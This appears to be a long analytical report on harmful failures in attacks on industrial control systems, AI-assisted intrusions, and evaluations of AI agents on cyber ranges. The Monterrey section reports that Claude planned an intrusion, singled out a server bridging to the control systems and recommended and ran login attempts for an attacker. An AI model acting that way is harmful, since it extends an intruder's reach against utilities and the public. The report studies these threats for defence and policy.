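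In another respect, the accidents overstate the danger from attackers, because the people who caused them already had permission to be on the network, while an attacker has to break in. Tierney writes that the computers an attacker must get through first, such as firewalls and engineers' workstations, almost always withstand conventional testing. Many failed attacks would end there, before they touched anything fragile. Skilled intruders who want to stay hidden also have a reason to avoid causing crashes, which would draw attention to them.

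At CERN, the ordinary scan crashed the device in 17 percent of tests, and a deliberate attempt to overload the controllers left 25 percent of them unresponsive until someone restarted them. By this rough comparison, the deliberate attack caused failures only about one and a half times as often as the scan on that equipment. But overloading a controller is a crude attack, and an intruder who understood the process could send it valid instructions instead. Records of scanning accidents don't show how much damage those instructions would do.

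The same fault may also last longer when an attacker causes it, because testers can call the control room, explain what they just did and stop. After an intrusion, operators may shut down healthy equipment while they look for the cause, as the crew did at Braham. The gas utility lost the use of its pipelines for four hours even though consultants it had hired caused the outage.

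## Attacks that missed their aim

The consultants who stopped the gas utility could explain what they had been trying to do. Attackers seldom explain their aims, so investigators have to infer them from the code, the target and the timing. How an attack is classified can depend on what they infer.

### Short outages from attempts at lasting damage

The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, known as Triton after its malware, caused two emergency shutdowns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported a US Justice Department official's view that the attackers wanted to cause physical damage by disabling a function that normally protects a refinery from "catastrophic failure". According to Hart Energy, prosecutors accused Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, of conspiring to hack the plant between May and September 2017. The Justice Department blamed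 both shutdowns on the conspirators in an announcement republished by the US military's information centre CSIAC. The charge may never reach court, since the United States has had to offer up to $10 million for help identifying or finding the defendants.

FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, was more cautious. In December 2017 it judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while still developing the ability to damage it. If so, they might have kept that ability in reserve and never used it. Either way, the attack was a harmful failure. The plant's owner lost production, and neither saboteurs nor intruders preparing for a possible later attack would have wanted to trip the safety system and risk discovery.

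Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response, said in 2019 that the plant and its supplier had taken the first shutdown for an equipment fault. The attackers stayed in the network until the second shutdown, two months later.

The December 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid is harder to classify. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, until operators restored it by hand. Many analysts at first thought the brief outage was a test or a demonstration. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, re-examined the evidence and argued that the attackers had meant the blackout to be the first stage of an attempt to damage equipment, which could have taken far longer to repair. He attributed the failure of the later stages to the attackers' own mistakes.

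If Slowik is right, the attack failed but still did harm, because people in Kyiv lost power for an hour when they might have lost it for much longer. If the attackers only wanted a demonstration, the attack succeeded fully. Slowik's argument rests largely on what the malware could do, which is good evidence of what the attackers had prepared for but weaker evidence of what they intended that night.

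### Harm that the attackers did not need

Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim so. DarkSide, the group that encrypted Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, demanded a ransom and received about $4.4 million. After the attack became a national crisis, the group announced that it wanted to make money, not to create problems for society. The statement was self-serving, but the ransom demand supports it.

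The attackers succeeded in getting their ransom from Colonial, but most of the harm came from a shutdown they had not asked for. Colonial kept its pipeline shut for about five days, filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel, and drivers bore much of the harm. An evaluator who counted only the ransom would miss nearly all of this, so estimates of the harm from successful attacks also have to include unintended effects.

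Precautionary shutdowns like Colonial's are common. In the *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) collected public reports of deliberate attacks with physical effects and estimated that such shutdowns historically accounted for about 30 percent of the resulting outages. They could not update the figure for 2025 because 65 percent of that year's public reports did not explain how the attack had affected operations.

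A ransom attack fails if the victim refuses to pay, but it can still do great harm. Ginter and colleagues describe an apparent ransomware attack that closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month in 2025. They put the loss at roughly $1 billion for the company and $2.5 billion for the British economy, including the company's suppliers. If the attackers wanted a ransom and never received one, the year's most expensive attack with physical effects failed from their point of view. The objection that failed attacks are too small to count therefore applies poorly to extortion.

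### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snowy, cold weather, attackers hit several Polish energy sites and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. In August, the team's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) added a second heat and power plant to the sites attacked.

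| Energy site | What happened | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Attackers damaged control equipment, and grid operators lost contact with the sites | None; the farms kept generating |
| Heat and power plant with almost 500,000 customers | Security software blocked malware meant to destroy data | None |
| Heat and power plant supplying about 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped for a short time | None |

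The site owners bore nearly all the cost, in damaged equipment, lost output and repairs. The manufacturing company seems to have been an extra, opportunistic target. The attackers tried to disrupt it with the same malware they used at the larger heat plant.

According to CERT Polska, the attack on that plant was meant to cut off customers' heat and failed to do so. The team also says the goal was to destroy data irreversibly. Both can be true, since the attackers may have meant to cut off the heat by destroying the data.

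The attack on the wind and solar farms succeeded if judged by an immediate aim of wrecking control equipment, but failed if judged by a wider aim of interrupting the electricity supply. CERT Polska writes that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The attackers may have overestimated the farms' importance or never expected a national blackout.

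Investigators also disagree about who the attackers were. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of the group Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's Federal Security Service. Nobody had publicly tied that group to a destructive attack before. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos instead attributes the attack to the group Electrum, with moderate confidence. Dragos also holds Electrum responsible for the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016, and notes that the Polish attack had less effect on operations than the group's earlier ones.

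The dispute over attribution affects how to judge the attackers' aim. If Dragos is right that Electrum was responsible, there is reason to think the attackers wanted a blackout, because Electrum had caused blackouts before. If CERT Polska is right, the group's history is much weaker evidence of what it wanted in Poland.

The stoppage at the smaller heat plant almost went unrecognized as an attack. Maintenance was under way that morning, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew of similar events and investigated anyway, for more than three months. The plant's recovery work had erased some of the evidence. Without the attacks elsewhere that day, the plant might well have gone on blaming the contractor. CERT Polska now stresses the importance of reporting unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

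Ginter and colleagues wrote their report before the incident at this plant became public. They called the Polish attack a near miss and left it out of their total of 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025, because power and heat had kept flowing. The stopped turbine would apparently have qualified the attack for that total. The damage at the wind and solar farms might have qualified it too, since the report's criteria include equipment damage, but only if controllers that no longer start count as damaged equipment.

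### ZionSiphon and the Israeli food plant

Many recent attempts to tamper with industrial systems appear "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the ICS CERT team at the Russian security company Kaspersky. Its main example of clumsiness is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. A fault in one of the program's checks made it delete itself instead of acting.

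SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* describes hidden text in the malware about poisoning a population, which suggests that the aim was to cause serious harm. But DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) asks whether ZionSiphon was a first attempt at sabotage, a psychological operation or both. If its developers mainly wanted to frighten people, the press coverage partly achieved that even though the program never worked.

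Security companies disagreed about how much harm ZionSiphon could have done. Darktrace, which published the first analysis, thought it could have caused significant damage if it had activated. Dragos argues in *ZionSiphon* that the malware would have failed even with the fault repaired, because the rest of the code was full of errors and showed little or no knowledge of desalination. Dragos estimates that a working version would have taken months more work, and probably an intrusion into the target plant to gather information. Dragos has the stronger case, because it identifies errors throughout the program, and Kaspersky also judged the version researchers obtained too crude to use.

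Dragos calls ZionSiphon "a poor attempt at generating OT malware using an LLM" (large language model). Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also reports signs of AI-written code. Both companies point to invented names in the program, which match nothing in real plants and look like a model's guesses, though a person who had never seen a desalination plant could have invented names too. CyberScoop also reported that the developers appeared to have used AI, but it was relaying Dragos' analysis. AI probably wrote at least part of the program, but the evidence is the style of the code rather than a record of the developers using a model.

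ZionSiphon may therefore be an example of an AI-assisted attempt that failed harmlessly. As far as the published analyses show, it harmed no plant, though Dragos complains that the alarm about it drew defenders' attention away from more capable groups. Dragos also says its analysts regularly find similar tools, some apparently AI-generated, and that many do not work.

By contrast, the attackers who targeted an Israeli food producer destroyed refrigeration equipment and released refrigerant into the atmosphere. Rebuilding the system took engineers most of a week, partly because the replacement equipment did not match the original. The company bore the cost. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front directed by the Iranian state.

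Kaspersky concluded that the attackers were well prepared and understood how modern refrigeration systems work, because the changes they made fit together too well to be easily explained by luck. They also locked the operators out of the central controller. Their aim was almost certainly sabotage, so the attack fully succeeded.

These attackers did not always succeed. Kaspersky describes another case, possibly at the same site, in which their changes would have spoiled products if employees had not noticed them.

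Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* attributes the whole difference between ZionSiphon and the food plant attack to knowledge of the process. The two cases are evidence against treating clumsiness as the main danger, since the clumsy program damaged nothing and the attackers who understood the equipment destroyed it. But the comparison is imperfect because the food plant's attackers had already broken in, whereas researchers know ZionSiphon only from copies of the program, not from an intrusion at a plant. A fairer comparison would be with attackers who know little about industrial processes but have reached a working plant.

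### Groups that cannot predict their results

In a December 2025 joint advisory on pro-Russia hacktivists, the FBI, CISA and NSA describe the groups' activity as "haphazard attacks" because the groups cannot accurately predict the effect. The groups choose victims mainly because the victims' equipment is easy to reach. They often look up the company only after the intrusion, and they frequently misidentify it.

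On the same day, the US Justice Department announced charges connected with one of these groups, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. The department said the group's attacks on American public water systems damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. ABC 17 News reports that the group claimed a January 2024 attack in Muleshoe, Texas, which wasted tens of thousands of gallons.

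The department also alleges that in November 2024 the group attacked a meat processor in the Los Angeles area, spoiling meat and triggering an ammonia leak. MyNewsLA reports a loss of more than 2,000 pounds of meat, an evacuation of over four hours, and at least $5,000 in damages. The $5,000 figure may be a legal minimum rather than an estimate, because American computer crime law allows heavier penalties once losses reach that amount. The defendant, Victoria Dubranova, pleaded not guilty, so these accounts were still allegations when the department published them.

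The allegations suggest that attackers don't need to understand a plant to do real harm there. The meat processor's attackers may well have wanted to spoil the meat, since prosecutors say they shut off the refrigeration. It is less clear whether they wanted or expected an ammonia leak. If they did not, the attack partly succeeded and also caused an accident, so neither "clean success" nor "harmful failure" describes it well.

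The groups often post recordings of their intrusions online, and this interest in publicity makes their attacks even harder to classify. A group that films itself changing a setting and gets thousands of views has achieved something it wanted, even if it also meant to break the equipment and failed.

Prosecutors allege that a person associated with Russian military intelligence told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that this person's organisation paid for some of the services the group used. The members may have wanted attention while their alleged sponsor wanted disruption. The group at times had more than 100 members, including juveniles, and they probably did not all want the same thing.

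The groups exaggerate and sometimes name the wrong victim, so researchers cannot rely on their posts to count harmful failures. But discarding every claim would exclude some real cases. The agencies warn that continued attacks could have "grievous physical consequences".

### Why the cases give no failure rate

An attack's code occasionally leaves little doubt about its aim. Kaspersky's review also covers fast16, malware from 2005 that quietly altered the results of engineering simulations, but only when they modelled conditions like those in a nuclear weapon. Its developers almost certainly wanted to hinder a weapons programme, but no public evidence shows whether they succeeded.

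Analysts can total the harm from past attacks without knowing what the attackers intended. An hour's blackout harms the people of Kyiv equally whether the attackers wanted it to last an hour or a month. But analysts need to know the aim to divide the total between successes and failures, and so to estimate how much harm an evaluation would miss by counting only successes. For Ukraine, whether the whole outage counts as harm from a success or from a failure depends on whether Slowik is right.

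As with the scanning accidents, nobody knows how many attacks have been attempted. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024, but they call the 2025 total an underestimate because they include only public cases. They also exclude attacks without physical effects, so their count omits harmless failures.

Other researchers count attempts without knowing the outcomes. Help Net Security reports that the security company Cato Networks found 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries that received unwanted requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. Kaspersky describes a similar campaign in which attackers also tried to disrupt some devices, but the published research did not assess the effect.

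Dividing the 57 attacks by the 14,426 addresses would not give a meaningful rate, because the two numbers describe different activities by different people. Most of the 57 were probably ransomware attacks, many of which affected only office computers, while most of the requests Cato saw were only for data.

The count of harmful failures is also incomplete. The Polish heat plant at first blamed a contractor and the Saudi plant blamed its equipment, and only other attacks or a second shutdown revealed the mistakes. A plant that attackers stop only once, with no other attacks around the same time, may never learn that it was attacked. The known harmful failures range from a Polish turbine stoppage that no customer noticed to a Saudi plant's emergency shutdowns, and perhaps to a month without car production. These cases are not enough to estimate, even roughly, what share of failed attacks do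 harm.

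## Intrusions in which attackers used AI

An outage is evidence about AI misuse only if the attackers used AI and the AI helped cause the outage. Public evidence does not establish both for any of the four 2026 cases in this table.

| Case | Use of AI | Physical effect | Who stopped the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Documented in files from the attack | None found | Nothing stopped |
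| Siemens controllers in the United States | Reported by five US agencies | None reported | No stoppage reported |
| American water systems | Not shown | Stopped pumps, lost pressure, flooding | Attackers at some sites, operators at others |
| British power plant | Not shown | Four-day shutdown, according to press reports | Unknown |

### Monterrey, January 2026

The attack WaterWorld described, in which attackers built AI tools but never got into a water utility's control systems, took place in Monterrey. It was part of a larger campaign between December 2025 and February 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered material from the campaign in late February. They asked Dragos to help examine the intrusion at the utility, which provides water and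 drainage for the Monterrey area.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing, testing and revising the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main tool had 17,000 lines of code and used only publicly known methods, and Dragos found no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. But Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

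The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Within hours, Claude found a server that connects the office network to the industrial side and lets staff monitor and control equipment there. Claude rated the server a valuable target, and two rounds of automated login attempts followed, all of which failed. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere.

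Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, so the attempt on them was a harmless failure, even though the wider campaign succeeded as theft. The evidence of AI's role is unusually good because analysts of the Monterrey case had a large set of the attacker's tools. For ZionSiphon, the clumsy malware in Kaspersky's review, analysts had to infer the use of AI from the style of the code. The Monterrey tools also make it more likely that the attempt failed. The attacker kept revising them according to what worked, so a successful login would probably have left traces in later versions.

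The accounts differ on how far Claude acted unprompted. Dragos writes that the attacker "tasked" Claude with gathering intelligence across the office network, but also that Claude "independently" identified the server's importance. Both can be true, because an attacker who orders a broad survey may not know what it will find. SecurityWeek adds that the attacker had not specifically asked for industrial systems, and that Claude recommended the server as a priority. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organisation, writes in a notice to members, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), that the AI "recommended and executed" the login attempts.

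None of these accounts makes clear whether a person approved the attempts. SecurityWeek and WaterISAC relayed Dragos' findings, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Dragos describes an exchange of prompts and responses, and says it does not currently see attackers using AI that can compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously. A person therefore probably stayed in charge, but may have done little more than agree to Claude's suggestions.

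How much of the attempt we should attribute to AI depends partly on who chose the target. Dragos found that the attacker had no prior aim of targeting industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Without Claude's suggestion, the attacker might never have tried to log in to that server. In that case, AI added an attempt to the expected-harm sum, regardless of how it affected the chance of success. A test whose only goal was data theft would miss that added attempt.

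It is hard to say how close the utility came to harm. If a password had worked, someone who knew little about the plant could have seen its equipment and perhaps changed it. The consultants who stopped the gas utility were in a similar position, but they knew whom to call. The Monterrey attacker might equally have looked around, found nothing worth stealing and left.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

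In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in these controllers. They said the attackers were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The controllers are widely used in factories, power and water systems, chemical plants and food production. The agencies did not identify the attackers.

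The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation, which they call "an active threat". They judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their methods so that they could disrupt operations later. The agencies warn that disruption, safety incidents and equipment damage could happen, but they name no site where the scripts stopped a process or broke equipment, and they do not say how many victims there were.

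They do report that attackers both read and changed data on controllers, possibly to test what they could do. That is closer to physical harm than a survey of an office network, because even a trial change can disturb a running process. If the attackers only wanted information and practice, most of these intrusions presumably succeeded without harming anybody. But a script that accidentally froze an old controller would have caused a harmful failure.

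The agencies also write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need to develop working tools. They give no measurements, and their description of the threat does not explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. They may have intelligence that they cannot publish, since five agencies would be unlikely to agree on the statement without any.

Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, the company whose tests Sabin reported, says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that the reconnaissance is the first half of a disruptive attack and that the second half is easy once the first is done. This is a forecast, and his company sells security testing. The food plant attackers' skill with refrigeration suggests that the second half can still require considerable knowledge if the attackers want a particular result, though it may require much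 less if any stoppage will do.

### The attacks on American water systems

The attack that stopped Braham's pump in late July 2026 affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and others elsewhere. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA reported in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers had locked utilities out of their controllers, leaving staff unable to monitor or control some equipment. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure. The severity depended partly on what the controller did, since some only monitored equipment, and partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

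Counts of the attacks measure different things. The FBI and EPA said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources for its figure of at least a dozen states. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) combines press reports with analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The state totals in a summary of that work, Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, including 36 in Minnesota.

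The first federal figure for the number of systems came in late August. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July. Dividing 55 by 100 would not give the share of attempts that did harm, because CISA counted systems that attackers had targeted, while CSIS relied largely on the press, which is more likely to report an attack that has an effect. In late September, KSL's *Is our water safe?* (2026) still cited the FBI's figure of seven states.

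Most of the known damage was minor. Small Wars Journal reports that CSIS graded only one attack, in Georgia, as medium severity and all the others lower. In that attack, the intruders locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, which reduced water pressure and raised the risk of contamination. This appears to be the incident in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where McLaughlin reports that officials issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed overnight. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so a notice may be sensible before anyone has found contamination.

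The security company Field Effect reports that no Minnesota community issued such a notice and that drinking water quality there was unaffected. Across the affected states, officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. The harm was also limited because water systems generally do not connect to one another, so a disruption stays within one community, as the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains. Some systems, however, serve millions of people.

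Some of the shutdowns were the operators' choice. At Braham, the crew took the plant offline themselves after the pump had stopped, although the headline of an Associated Press story by Stengle and Tucker (2026), *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, attributes the shutdown to the hackers. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, likewise reports that some utilities switched to manual operation and took their systems offline. In Georgia, by contrast, the attackers seem to have stopped the pump station themselves. For most of the other sites, the public accounts do not distinguish the attackers' effects from the utilities' precautions.

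Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part in these attacks, and the FBI and EPA do not mention it in their notice. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attackers had gone after "very low-hanging fruit", meaning small utilities whose controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. He compared the attacks to one in late 2023 on a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An attacker needs little skill to break into such poorly protected controllers, even without AI.

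The FBI and EPA explain at least part of the number of victims by similarities between their networks. Outside contractors had set up several of the networks in similar ways, so an attacker who had found a way into one could repeat it at the others. This explanation is simpler than AI automation, which the number of victims might also suggest.

Some experts connect the water attacks with the Siemens scripts, which would give AI at least an indirect role. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, thinks the scripts continue the same suspected Iranian activity, according to a report from The Register reproduced in Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). She may be right, but the July notice concerns controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, and the FBI had seen the July attackers' methods used only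 on those. Even if one group ran both campaigns, it might have used AI in only one.

The attackers' identity is also unsettled. US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), but by late August the federal government had not formally attributed the attacks. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no known Iranian group had claimed responsibility, whereas CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* states that the group CyberAv3ngers had. Analysts also disagree about whether Iran was sending a limited message or doing about as much as it could, so the whole wave of attacks is as hard to classify as the one on Braham.

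### The British power plant

British authorities have published even less about the power plant that closed around the same time. Sources told The Telegraph that it was offline for four days, according to Zorz (2026) in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. The government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026).

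It is not known whether the attackers stopped the plant or the operators shut it down as a precaution. The length of the outage doesn't show which happened, because staff may keep a plant closed while they look for intruders, long after they could have restarted it. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could count as quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

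No one has shown that the attackers used AI. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. He had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but even if they were, that would not show what tools they used in Britain. The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that the main purpose may have been to demonstrate access to critical infrastructure. If so, the attackers could have succeeded without stopping the plant, and the owner's four days of lost output might have been incidental.

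### Attributing harm to AI

Experts largely agree that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need. Mueller said that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully. Dragos and the five agencies hold similar views, and Monterrey is a well-documented example. But this evidence is about the effort of preparing an attack, not how often the attack then succeeds, fails harmlessly or stops something by mistake.

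When AI saves attackers time, the most obvious effect on expected harm is that they can make more attempts. If AI cut preparation from ten days to one, an attacker limited only by preparation time could make ten times as many. The real increase could be much smaller, because state hackers may wait for orders and criminals may worry about being caught. Nobody has published a count of attempts made with and without AI that would allow a comparison.

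By reducing the expertise an attack requires, AI helps only attackers who were held back by a lack of it. The July attackers apparently were not, since they could disrupt water systems through controllers that still had default passwords. AI may therefore add little to the chance of a crude outage at a badly protected site, and more to the chance of a planned attack that requires an understanding of the process. This counts against the idea that AI will mainly increase the number of failed attacks that cause harm. The Monterrey case is some evidence for that idea, because AI pointed out a way into a control system to someone with no apparent interest in such systems.

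Even if investigators proved that an attacker used AI, they would not know how much of the harm to attribute to it. Suppose they found an AI-written script behind one of the stopped pumps. They would still need to know whether the attackers could have stopped the pump without it, and the Aliquippa attack suggests they could. If AI only let them stop it a week earlier, it changed the date of the outage and perhaps freed them to attack another town in the week they saved. The second town's outage would then be the harm to attribute to AI, even though investigators found the script in the first.

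A rise in attacks is not good evidence of AI's effect either. On 30 July, CISA (2026) reported a "significant increase" in the targeting of water controllers. AI models had improved greatly by then, but a war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February, had also given the suspected attackers a new reason to attack. A simple comparison with the previous year could not separate the war's effect from AI's.

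The public record could understate or overstate AI's role in these attacks. A utility can see what a script did to its equipment but often can't tell who or what wrote it. Investigators rarely recover as many files as Gambit did from the Mexican campaign, so AI may have contributed to some of the attacks where nobody has shown it. But news outlets and security companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, because it makes a better story and helps sell security products. The Axios article *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* uses the American water attacks and the British power plant as its main examples, although these are the two cases with outages and no demonstrated use of AI.

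When investigators identify an attack, AI companies could help by searching their records, though they would find nothing if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers. The companies might also find failed attempts that the victims never noticed. To learn whether AI changes the rate of harmful failure, someone would have to match those records with what happened at each plant and compare the results with those of similar attempts made without AI.

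## Tests of AI agents on simulated and real control systems

Test designers, unlike investigators of real attacks, know the attacker's goal and whether AI is helping, and can watch what happens to the equipment. Tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) could therefore provide the failure rates missing from the public record. But none of the six tests in this table has produced a published rate of unintended damage.

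| Test | Task | What counted as success | Unintended damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Attack a simulated industrial site | Completing the whole attack | Possible in principle; the results mention none |
| Frenos | Plan an attack on an industrial system | A complete plan | Impossible, because nobody carried out the plans |
| AgentCyberRange | Break into web applications and simulated office networks | Proof of a working attack or of control over a computer | Possible, but not part of the score |
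| CritBench | Analyse and manipulate an emulated electricity substation | A correct answer or the intended change to a device | Possible in about a quarter of the tasks, but not part of the score |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Recreate attacks on a model of a water plant | A reproduced attack | Possible in principle; the results mention none |
| Forescout | Adapt an attack on one controller to another | A working attack on the second controller | The experiment destroyed the controller, and the researchers reported it |

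These tests measure what an AI system can do alone or with experts directing it. Trials with human participants measure how much AI helps the people who use it.

### Cooling Tower and the office network in front of it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, simulates an attack on an industrial control system using a cyber range called Cooling Tower, which also contains ordinary office computing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part and did not complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet completed the range.

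In May, however, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. The same version also completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimates of harm.

AISI's summary does not report how the seven failed attempts on Cooling Tower ended. The score of 3 out of 10 would be the same whether they all stalled harmlessly in the office network or all disrupted the industrial equipment. In the second case, harmful failures would be more than twice as common as clean successes. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

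In April, AISI wrote that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. The Decoder reported the same about the tests of GPT-5.5. The ranges therefore leave out the people who might shut down a plant when they discover an intruder, as Colonial Pipeline's staff did.

AISI planned to add monitoring and real-time incident response to later ranges. An agent would then have a reason to avoid detection, but the tests would include protective shutdowns only if someone also played the plant's operators.

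AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company network, not a power plant. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results.

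*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

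These results weaken the case for treating failed attacks on industrial sites as harmless. When agents got no further than the office computers, their failures could hardly affect a physical process, except by prompting operators to shut it down. An agent that gets past the office network can make mistakes on the control equipment. A more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes there, but Zero Energy can't test this because it has no control equipment.

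### Attack plans that nobody carried out

The security company Frenos tested a much earlier stage of an attack. According to Sabin, it gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve specific objectives. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. The three best models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts.

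Other models did much worse. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent and the best American one in 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the ten models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have raised the scores.

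Nobody carried out the plans, so the test could not show side effects and is not evidence for Sabin's warning about unsuccessful attacks. If each model made the same number of attempts, each of the best three produced about 25 failed plans. Some of these plans might have done nothing at a real plant because they went wrong at the start, while others might have stopped a process. A complete plan could also fail, since it depends on the quality of the information about the target.

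A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail to produce a complete plan either by declining to write one or by writing one that is dangerously wrong. Only the wrong plan could hurt anyone, so an evaluator interested in harm would want to separate the two cases.

Planning tests could still provide some evidence about harmful failure. Frenos, or another evaluator with a similar collection, could ask plant engineers to read a sample of the failed plans and judge which would have disturbed a process. This would cost far less than building a range and would put no equipment at risk. The result would depend on the engineers' judgement and would miss mistakes that attackers made while following a good plan.

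### Why partial credit does not measure harm

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public test of AI agents built by researchers at Fudan University. The test includes eight simulated networks containing 156 computers, and a separate set of 15 real web applications with 110 known weaknesses. The networks resemble those of ordinary companies and contain no industrial equipment. An agent gets credit for a computer only if the test software finds evidence that the agent controlled it. The best of the six systems tested ran on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 31.7 percent of the network tasks and 16.1 percent of the web tasks.

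Liu and colleagues warn that their checks "may undercount partial progress" and may miss valid routes that the designers did not expect. More generous scoring could fix both problems and would show more accurately what the agents can do, but it would still not measure what they broke.

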